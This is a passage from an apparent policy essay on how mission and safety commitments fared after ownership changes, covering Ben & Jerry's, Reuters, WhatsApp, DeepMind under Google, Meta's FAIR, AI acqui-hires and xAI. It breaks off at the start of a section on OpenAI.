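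Kim's later article for managers, *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (2024), attributes many departures to cultural differences and a loss of autonomy. Founders' exits and forced integration or relocation also affect whether people stay. Many who leave start new companies, and some compete with the buyer. This gives acquired staff some bargaining power, which matters when the target is an AI laboratory, because a few people there may be very hard to replace. But if the employees who care most about an old promise leave first, the new owner can drop that promise more easily.

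### Safety promises are missing from the data

None of these studies recorded whether a company had made safety commitments, such as promises to test, delay or refuse something, or whether it later kept them. The researchers used valuations, patents, citations, departures and unfinished projects because companies and governments keep records of them.

A fall in novelty isn't necessarily bad for safety. A listed company that takes up more conventional projects may have dropped either a dangerous line of research or safety research that no customer would pay for. A buyer that closes a project could be protecting its profits, the public or both. A company could also break an important promise without losing any inventors or changing what it patents.

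A study like Seru's could test this if many laboratories had made dated promises and plans to sell some of those laboratories had then fallen through by chance. Far too few AI laboratories have made such promises and then been sold, so the evidence about them has to come from individual companies.

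## Companies that tried to protect a mission from their owners, 1984–2025

Outside AI, a few companies have operated for decades under rules meant to stop their owners from putting profit first. They sell ice cream, news, chocolate and medicines, so their missions have little to do with the dangers of research. But their histories show what owners did when they had good reason to break a promise made before they owned the company.

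### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, 2000–2020

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They opposed giving growth hormones to cows and promised livable wages. When the company went public in 1984, they kept control through a special class of shares. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business.

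The law did not clearly force Ben & Jerry's directors to sell the company. Vermont law let them consider the community and the benefits of staying independent (Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026). Delaware's Court of Chancery has since confirmed that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get the highest price (Sidley, *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors*, 2026).

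To win the deal for Ben & Jerry's, Unilever accepted an unusual 11-seat board on which it held only two seats. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of themselves. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand. It controlled charitable giving and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that a majority reasonably thought would damage the brand.

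Unilever kept control of the finances, the operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board. Grossman and Hart would call these powers residual rights. Unilever also appointed the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately reported. The directors could therefore decide what the brand stood for, but had no staff of their own to carry out the decision.

For about twenty years, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their arguments in private. The board released flavours in support of Barack Obama and action on climate change. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected and Unilever kept the factory open. Unilever also kept funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, long after its ten-year promise to maintain charitable contributions expired. Still, the directors considered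 suing more than once, and because the negotiations were private, outsiders can't tell how often the directors gave way.

### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence in Israel and the territories it controls since the late 1980s. On 19 July 2021, after years of pressure from activists, the company announced it would end sales in the occupied territories and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, had wanted this, but the chief executive added a sentence against its wishes, saying the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so the brand probably could not stay in Israel if it stopped selling in the territories.

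At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, as did consumers in Israel and a group of Unilever's shareholders. Fried and Reiter probably make too much of two other events, a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value and the later departure of its chief executive. The shares fell in the same week as disappointing financial results, and one of the news reports they cite blames commodity prices. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of the company. The boycott clearly hurt Unilever, but nobody has shown by how much.

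In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to him, along with the Hebrew and Arabic trademarks. His licence had been about to expire, but now he could sell the ice cream there indefinitely. Ben & Jerry's board sued within days. Van Voris (2022), in *Ben & Jerry's independent board votes to sue parent Unilever*, reported the board's claim that the deal put the brand's integrity at risk.

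The two sides settled that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million, in two instalments, for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It later added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers, for at least ten years. Mittal and Unilever then disagreed over which groups to fund, and an arbitrator found in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably rejected her first choices. In November the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and threatening to dismantle the board, which Unilever denied.

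Fried and Reiter argue that the directors had exceeded their mandate, because the agreement tied them to the company's "historical social mission", which concerned farming, the environment and charity. The company's articles also called that mission "nonpartisan". But the same articles mention eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", and the agreement specifically gave the board a say over licences. These texts support the directors more than Fried and Reiter allow, though the directors' position was much weaker in practice because Unilever owned the business and could sell it.

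### Removing the guardians

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. As it took over Ben & Jerry's, Magnum changed the company's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had left by late January 2026 and that the other two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

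Mittal, the former chair of Ben & Jerry's, wrote that the board existed to make the mission last and that the owners had this backwards (BakeryandSnacks, *Unilever faces defamation suit from former Ben & Jerry's chair*, 2026). Magnum says she was abusive and fostered a toxic culture (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation.

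The owners also stopped paying the foundation in 2025. Alfred (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* that an audit had found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls, though the foundation disputes the findings. The foundation had to leave its offices in July 2026 and will suspend operations on 31 December unless it wins in court.

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026)). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments. The merger agreement said Ben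 & Jerry's could get an injunction against breaches, but the owner controls Ben & Jerry's. Magnum asked the court to drop the company from the case, and Just Food quotes Magnum as saying it was satisfied that the court agreed.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman that Magnum had added the directors improperly (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). The company replied that it was following the merger agreement. The new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, 2026), so Magnum has chosen who interprets the mission rather than abolishing it.

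In October the founders were still trying to separate the brand from Magnum (Neerman, 2026, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*). The dispute has not hurt sales so far, which have grown 9% in the year to date (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

The board meets the first two conditions of the test, because it dates from the sale and Unilever had strong reasons to override it after 2021. Its result on the third is poor but has some value, because removing the directors took the owners about four and a half years, two lawsuits and an expensive settlement. That would deter an owner with a small grievance, and it may partly explain why there was little open conflict before 2021.

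### Fried and Reiter's case against guardians

Most critics of mission guardians think they will do too little. Weiss, for instance, expects investors, partners and founders to wear them down, and other legal scholars expect the same of employees who own shares. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter accept that this can happen. They add that guardians may also do too much, and they reach this conclusion in five steps:

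1. A company takes money from people who want a return, then lets someone else decide how much of that return to give up for the mission.
2. The guardians choose their own successors, and investors cannot remove them. They are "agents without principals", answerable to nobody.
3. A mission such as benefiting society is open-ended, so no pay scheme can reward guardians for achieving it, as shares reward managers for raising profits.
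4. With nobody to check them and no stake in the outcome, guardians may impose large losses on investors.
5. For the same reasons they may misjudge their own mission and set it back, which is worse than doing nothing.

They call the combination of the last two "double trouble" and find it at Ben & Jerry's and in OpenAI's 2023 attempt to dismiss Altman. They think Anthropic has avoided it so far, perhaps because a large enough majority of its stockholders can remove its guardians, a failsafe that also weakens the guardians. They also warn regulators that guardians at one or two AI companies may achieve little, since unguarded competitors will do whatever a guarded company refuses to do.

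The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is weaker than it seems, because nobody pays judges or hospital trustees by results either, and we rely on careful selection, reputation and legal duties to keep them honest. It supports the view that guardians are unpredictable, but it is little evidence of how often they do harm. Our evidence on that is two failures, and the one at Ben & Jerry's followed two decades that Fried and Reiter themselves describe as working well enough.

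The Ben & Jerry's case also fits the usual criticism better than Fried and Reiter suggest. The directors set back their own cause because the owner controlled the staff, the money and the assets, and could undo their decisions. Directors with more authority might have got what they wanted, though Fried and Reiter are right that the structure provided no way to determine whether that would have been good for anyone else.

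Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper covers, but he doesn't name the dispute or the side that called him. Most of the documents he and Reiter quote are public, so readers can check the history, but the pair's judgements about who behaved recklessly deserve more caution.

Fried and Reiter also say that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians who can override them for a mission that everyone understood from the start to conflict sharply with profit. The list is this short mainly because of the last condition, which excludes companies whose missions cost investors money only occasionally. Those companies are the least likely to have a public crisis. The condition also fits Ben & Jerry's badly, because Fried and Reiter write that nobody in 2000 would have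 imagined the later conflict. If Ben & Jerry's counts, several news organisations probably should as well.

### The share that protects Reuters

The British newspapers that owned the news agency Reuters agreed in 1941 on principles to protect its independence. The first was that Reuters must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. When the agency listed its shares in 1984, many people worried that a new owner would ignore this. Reuters therefore issued a single Founders Share to a separate company run by trustees whom investors do not choose. If anyone tried to take control or change the rules protecting the principles, the trustees could use that share to outvote all the others combined. Reuters' articles of association also barred any one shareholder from holding 15% or more.

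In 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, offered to buy Reuters. Thomson's controlling family would own about 53% of the combined business, which broke the first principle. The trustees could have blocked the deal, but they made an exception for the family. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, said the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive. In return, the family's holding company promised to support the principles and to vote as the trustees directed on anything the trustees thought threatened those principles. The merger went ahead in 2008, and the trustees received a similar share in Thomson Reuters.

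The limit on ownership did not hold the first time a buyer seriously tested it, though the trustees had enough power to win concessions in return. The rule against biased news has lasted, but that is weaker evidence about whether such protections work. Banks and newspapers pay Reuters largely because they trust it, so the Thomsons have had little reason to interfere. The trustees seem never to have cast their blocking vote.

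Guaranteed revenue may have protected the Reuters newsroom at least as well. When Thomson Reuters sold most of its financial data business in 2018, the buyer agreed to buy Reuters news for 30 years, paying at least $325 million a year.

Other publishers have also tried to limit their owners' control over senior editors. *The Economist* has outside shareholders, but independent trustees must approve the appointment of its editor. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought *The Wall Street Journal* in 2007, it accepted a committee with a say over the hiring and firing of senior editors. The managing editor resigned a few months later. The committee found out only after he had agreed to go, and its complaint changed nothing.

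### Foundations that own companies

Foundations control some very large companies, including Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. Fried and Reiter set such companies aside because the foundations need their profits. Neither of these two foundations has much reason to sacrifice profit. The trust that controls Hershey spends its income on a school for children in need. The foundation behind Novo Nordisk funds medical research and charitable work, and it also exists to give the company a stable owner.

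Hershey's history mostly supports them, but in July 2002 the trustees, who had more than half the school's money in a single stock, put the company up for sale. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Workers and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for the town, and the state's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court. A judge blocked the sale in September. The trustees then voted 10 to 7 to turn down an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing gum company.

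In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped the trust that controlled Hershey from selling the company, although both the trust and the other shareholders stood to gain. Legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth and left the school the trust funds worse off too. They did not measure what the town of Hershey gained. The case shows that a state can block a company's sale even when its owners want to sell. The attorney general had previously encouraged the trustees to diversify, so they could not have predicted which interest he would defend.

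Novo Nordisk's controlling foundation used its power in 2025 for commercial reasons. The company was losing ground in the market for obesity drugs, and the foundation wanted faster changes to the board than the directors would accept. That October the company's chairman and six other independent directors announced they would leave, and the foundation's own chairman took over. The episode shows that a controlling foundation can act when it wants to, but not whether it would give up a profitable drug on principle.

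Some companies avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. At Bosch, the German engineering company, a charity owns about 94% of the equity but has no votes, and a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. This structure works for a company that can pay for its own growth, but an AI laboratory that has to raise billions of dollars for chips can't easily copy it.

### WhatsApp: encryption and advertising

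WhatsApp had no person or body assigned to protect its mission from its owners. Its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising and collected little information about users. When Facebook (now Meta) agreed to buy the messaging service for $19 billion in February 2014, Koum told users that ads would still not interrupt their conversations. He joined Facebook's board, and both founders stayed to run the service.

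The promise about data failed first. In August 2016 WhatsApp said it would share users' phone numbers and some information about their activity with Facebook, partly to improve Facebook's advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the advertising use. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million, well under 1% of what it had paid for WhatsApp, because the company had told the Commission in 2014 that accounts on the two services could not be reliably matched.

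Acton told Forbes in 2018 that his contract let him and Koum claim all their shares early if Facebook began making money from WhatsApp without their consent. Facebook's lawyers argued that the clause did not apply because the company was only exploring the idea. Acton chose not to fight and left in 2017, giving up about $850 million. Koum left the following year. In June 2025 Meta introduced advertising in WhatsApp's Updates tab, which is separate from private chats. WhatsApp was no longer free of advertising, although the change was consistent with the literal wording of Koum's statement about interrupted conversations.

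Encryption lasted much better. WhatsApp began adding end-to-end encryption in November 2014 and finished in April 2016. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages its servers pass on. Personal messages still had this protection when the ads arrived in 2025. Meta could share more data just by rewriting a policy, but to remove encryption it would have to send new software to billions of phones, where outside researchers could discover the change.

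The comparison is somewhat unfair to policies. Encryption never hid who was messaging whom, or when, and Meta found other ways to earn money from the service, so it had less reason to remove encryption than to allow ads. Meta also still writes the software and could weaken the encryption. Strictly speaking, encryption fails the test's first condition, because WhatsApp added it after the sale, while the founders were still there. It lasted after they left because a later manager would have had to remove it publicly.

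## AI laboratories inside larger companies, 2014–2026

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory whose founders had asked for safeguards. Google reportedly agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to let an ethics board control the laboratory's most dangerous work. By late 2026, Google was supplying its AI to the Pentagon for any lawful purpose, and no one had reported the board stopping anything.

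### The terms of DeepMind's sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $600 million. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation in the magazine 1843, DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. Hassabis wanted Google's money and computing power, and spent much of 2013 negotiating to get them without losing control.

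The military condition is known mainly from recollection. Hassabis told an interviewer in 2015 that the terms of Google's acquisition kept DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work. He negotiated the deal and so should know its terms, but neither company has published them. Outsiders therefore can't check how the terms define military use, how long they last or whether they cover systems that Google later built on DeepMind's research.

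The evidence about the board is more detailed but comes mostly from anonymous sources. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind never named the members and refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

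Elon Musk's chief of staff later recalled one meeting of a DeepMind safety council, held in 2015 at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk thought the meeting was worthless. The council included outsiders, so it may not have been the board that Hodson's sources described. In October 2017, DeepMind opened a public "ethics and society" unit to study the effects of new technologies (*Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence*, 2017). People sometimes confuse this research unit with the secret board.

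Even if the agreement was as strong as Hodson's source believed, it covered only a technology that didn't exist yet, and somebody would have had to decide when it had arrived. Google owned everything else, so it held what Grossman and Hart call the residual rights, including the right to set the budget, choose the customers and reorganise the laboratory.

### Patient data and Google Health

Google left DeepMind mostly alone at first. Hodson thinks this was partly because many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and might have left for Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity, above all in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go. Larry Page, who ran Google's parent company Alphabet, shared Hassabis's interest in AGI. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, so it needed this goodwill. Around 2019, Hassabis had enough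 authority to turn down a joint venture with OpenAI, according to four people who knew about the offer.

The health division lost its independence sooner. Suleyman ran DeepMind Health, which built an app called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. In 2016 he promised in writing that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He also set up a panel of independent reviewers. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. Several people familiar with his decision told Hodson that he left because he thought the panel was window-dressing, and that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of that exchange. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, defended the arrangement, saying members could speak openly about what they found.

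In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind Health. Partner hospitals got three days' notice, according to records released under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that the change did not allow Google to use patient data in its other products. Suleyman's promise was still in doubt, because Streams itself was about to become a Google product. The hospitals could refuse to transfer their contracts, but the reviewers could only complain.

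### The failed attempt at independence

DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for more legal independence. They proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks in April. An ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*).

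These reports also rely on unnamed people, but they cast doubt on the strength of the 2014 agreement. Founders who already had firm legal control of AGI would have had less reason to negotiate for years over a new structure, though the founders may also have wanted to protect the rest of the laboratory, which the agreement left to Google. Google could easily justify its refusal because it had paid DeepMind's losses since 2014, and an independent DeepMind could have kept its best work from Google.

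Hassabis later said he doubted that a governance board would "do the right thing" under real pressure. He now prefers mutual trust and a part in Google's decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until 2026, quotes this remark in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) and points out that Hassabis reached this conclusion only after Google had refused him a board. Turner agrees that a board might fail under pressure, but thinks an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure with less transparency, and with shares and friendships at stake.

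In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. According to Fortune (2023), Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said one team with Google's computing power would speed up progress. Hassabis became head of the combined Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and gave up managing large teams.

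The merger gave Hassabis more staff and influence, and it tied DeepMind much more closely to Google's business. DeepMind now had to build Gemini, the family of models behind Google's products. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner with more at stake watches researchers more closely, and publishing at DeepMind did become harder. Researchers there had complained to Hodson about layers of internal approval as early as 2019. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was holding back some generative AI papers for six months.

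### Project Maven

Google's employees, meanwhile, had won a company-wide promise about weapons. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract, and at least 13 resigned (TechSpot). In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That October Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because the work might conflict with the principles.

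The employees had no formal authority over these decisions. They won because Google needed skilled engineers who could easily find other jobs, and because the company had fairly little to lose. According to internal emails obtained by reporters, Maven was initially worth about $15 million, though managers hoped for much more. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

The ban on weapons lasted six years and eight months, but Google resumed working with armed forces well before it ended. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting off the service or denying it to particular government bodies. Google says the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified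 military uses. In December 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, with no visible result.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, told Axios that a project's benefits would have to "substantially outweigh the risks of harm" and that the company's values had not changed (Axios, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He has since defended helping democratically elected governments with work such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. That is a serious reason for the change, but Google still dropped a promise. Turner objects that a principle has to bind people before they know what a particular case is worth to them, which Hassabis's new standard does not do.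 Google could remove the list just by editing a web page because nobody outside the company could enforce it.

### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose" (Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). The contract is secret, and most of the known details come from a leak to the news site The Information. Google and the Pentagon reportedly agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But Google can't veto a lawful use, and it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own safety settings (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*,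 2026).

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful (Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). He also thought that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gave some guarantee against mass surveillance, though OpenAI had published only a small part of its terms. Google said it was proud to support national security as part of "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

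Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He thought a few people Google could hardly replace would matter more than a hundred engineers, so he concentrated on Dean, and about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to intervene. In March 2026 Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over similar terms. Turner quotes a New York Times report that Dean's signature worried some Pentagon officials, who remembered the 2018 protest over Maven and feared that Google might back out again.

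Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body with seven seats, two of them for Google's cloud business. The body could delay a contract by ten days at most. Dean and Pichai could overrule it, but all of Google's AI staff would learn that they had done so from a yearly report. The plan would have only slightly discouraged Google from breaking a promise. Hassabis asked two senior policy officials to assess it, and Turner says he never heard their verdict. Google signed about four weeks after he first sent the proposal.

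His account is one-sided, and he couldn't know what executives said to Pichai in private. He mentions one senior person who worked hard to stop the deal. The reported terms suggest any private pressure achieved very little.

Hassabis, Legg, Dean and DeepMind had also signed a public pledge in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner rejects the possible defence that a contract which merely fails to prohibit such weapons does not support them, because Google gave up the ability to restrict how the Pentagon uses its models. Only the signers' willingness to resign could enforce the pledge. Dean left Google in August 2026, and Turner credits him with honouring the pledge but notes that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon.

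Others left citing the contract, including Turner and a Google director who resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October two DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, told the BBC why they had quit. Kirsch said Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses and to know little about them, according to a Chinese account of the BBC's report (Wang, 2026, *I Am Ashamed of My Work*). Google replied that it reviews all such contracts against its AI principles and protects staff who raise concerns.

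Liguori also said her contract barred her from ever criticising Google. Breese credits her campaign with helping force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff. This was a real concession, but it did not change the Pentagon contract.

Employees had less power than in 2018. The letter against classified work had about 600 signatures when Google signed the deal and roughly 1,000 a week later. Alphabet had grown from about 85,000 employees to about 190,000, so the share who signed a protest letter fell from around one in twenty in 2018 to around one in two hundred. Nolan's interviewees attributed the decline to layoffs, the prospect that AI would replace engineers, and Google's closure of internal mailing lists after Maven. Many employees did not know about the contract because Google never announced it internally.

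Google also had more to lose by refusing. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for rejecting such terms. Several competitors had accepted them, and on 1 May the department named eight companies with agreements for classified networks (EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Google still refuses some military work. It stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and Turner accepts this as evidence that the review process sometimes constrains what Google does. A reviewer can reject a project that is plainly about weapons, but cannot assess how a system will be used when the customer may choose any lawful use later and keep it secret.

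The 2018 principles fail the test's first requirement because Google's management wrote them and could rewrite them. The 2014 military condition is a better case for the test, because DeepMind's founders obtained it before the sale and the Pentagon contract gave Google a strong reason to ignore it. If the condition covers Gemini and nobody has quietly changed it, Google has given away its ability to keep the promise and has faced no visible penalty. The founders are the obvious people to object, but they sold their shares, Hassabis and Legg work for Google, and Suleyman left in 2022.

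### Meta's research laboratory

Facebook, now Meta, built its own AI laboratory instead of buying one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, became the first director of Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in December 2013. He has often said he took the job on the understanding that the laboratory would publish its work, which it did for about ten years. It also gave away PyTorch, the software that many AI researchers use to build models. From 2023 Meta let outsiders download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its Llama language models. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of Meta's votes, argued in a public letter in July 2024 that open models were good for Meta and safer for the world.

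None of this bound Zuckerberg. After Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which absorbed FAIR and the product teams. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The division cut about 600 jobs in October, some of them at FAIR, and LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company. The division released its first major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

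The model of Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein describes this handover well. LeCun thought that language models would never lead to human-level intelligence and wanted to work on something else. Meta lost little by letting him do so while products were far away. Once Zuckerberg thought a very valuable product was near, he wanted everyone to work towards it, and Meta had more to lose by letting researchers pursue other ideas.

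Openness was a promise about publication, and people disagree about whether it makes AI safer. LeCun believes it does, because many people can examine and improve an open model. Critics reply that nobody can recall weights once they are public, or stop someone from removing their safeguards. Meta's change of policy may therefore have reduced some risks, but it also meant that outside researchers could learn much less about the company's models.

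### Hiring the leaders and leaving the company

Since 2024, large technology companies have often obtained a start-up's people and technology without buying the start-up. The large company hires the founders and the researchers it wants, and pays for a licence to use the technology. The start-up passes much of that payment to its investors, who would otherwise have little reason to let the founders go. The start-up continues as a separate legal entity, with its existing customers and lawsuits.

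| Start-up | Buyer and date | Reported payment | What happened to the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Turned to selling AI to businesses |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Stopped building its own large models; bankrupt in October 2026 |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest within days |

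After a buyer hires a start-up's researchers, it decides what they work on. The start-up's board keeps formal authority over the company but loses most of the people who could carry out an ambitious decision. Kim found that ordinary acquisitions often drive employees away, whereas in these deals the buyer pays for exactly the employees it wants. Competition authorities also scrutinize these deals less, although Britain's regulator decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, then cleared it.

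Inflection had made more written promises than most start-ups. Suleyman had founded it in 2022 as a public benefit corporation, and in July 2023 it joined Google, OpenAI and others in making voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including testing by outside experts before release. When Suleyman and most of the roughly 70 staff went to Microsoft, the charter stayed with Inflection, where it bound the directors of a company that no longer did frontier research. The White House commitments still applied to the researchers' work only because Microsoft happened to have signed them too. Inflection's investors might have sued over the charter, but they had little financial reason to, since they had just got their money back with a profit.

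Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not release a chatbot they had built there, and founded Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters. Google rehired them in 2024 along with about 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees. Two months later, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, and other families later sued too. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases.

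Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had been worth more than $1 billion, but in early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The lawsuits and the loss of its young users must also have hurt the business, so we can't tell how much of the collapse came from losing its founders. The staff who stayed had to run a risky product without the people who had designed it.

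Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' conversations, which were among the most sensitive things the company owned. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data where a company's privacy policy forbids it, so a judge has to consider the policy before a new owner takes over. The company says adult users' data will move to the buyer but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. If the court approves those terms, users will have gained some protection because public officials could appear before a judge on their behalf, which nobody could do for Inflection's charter.

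### xAI's benefit status

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. Its directors had to consider its overall effect on society and the environment, but only the company and people connected with it, such as shareholders and directors, could sue to enforce that duty. xAI had dropped its benefit status by 9 May 2024 without announcing it, and this became public only in August 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission.

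In May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. xAI released a draft in February 2025. No one could penalise it for missing its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

xAI had meanwhile merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Four of xAI's twelve founders had already left, and two more announced their departures about a week later. The remaining researchers now worked for a rocket and satellite company with large government contracts. If xAI had kept its benefit status, the sale to SpaceX would have tested whether that duty could survive a new parent company. Musk controlled xAI before and after each of these changes, so the episode mainly shows how quietly a controlling shareholder can remove such a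 duty.

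## OpenAI: donors, Microsoft and the board dispute, 2015–2024

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid having an owner, unlike DeepMind's, who sold their company and then asked its owner for independence. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they feared what DeepMind might build inside Google. Eight years later, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive but had to reinstate him within a week.

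Much of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, which a jury rejected in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The case made public many private emails and text messages and hours of sworn testimony, but each side picked the documents that helped it. OpenAI (2024) published its own selection of Musk's emails, and GeekWire, a technology news site, describes the Microsoft exhibits as a partial record chosen to support Musk.

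### The nonprofit's promises

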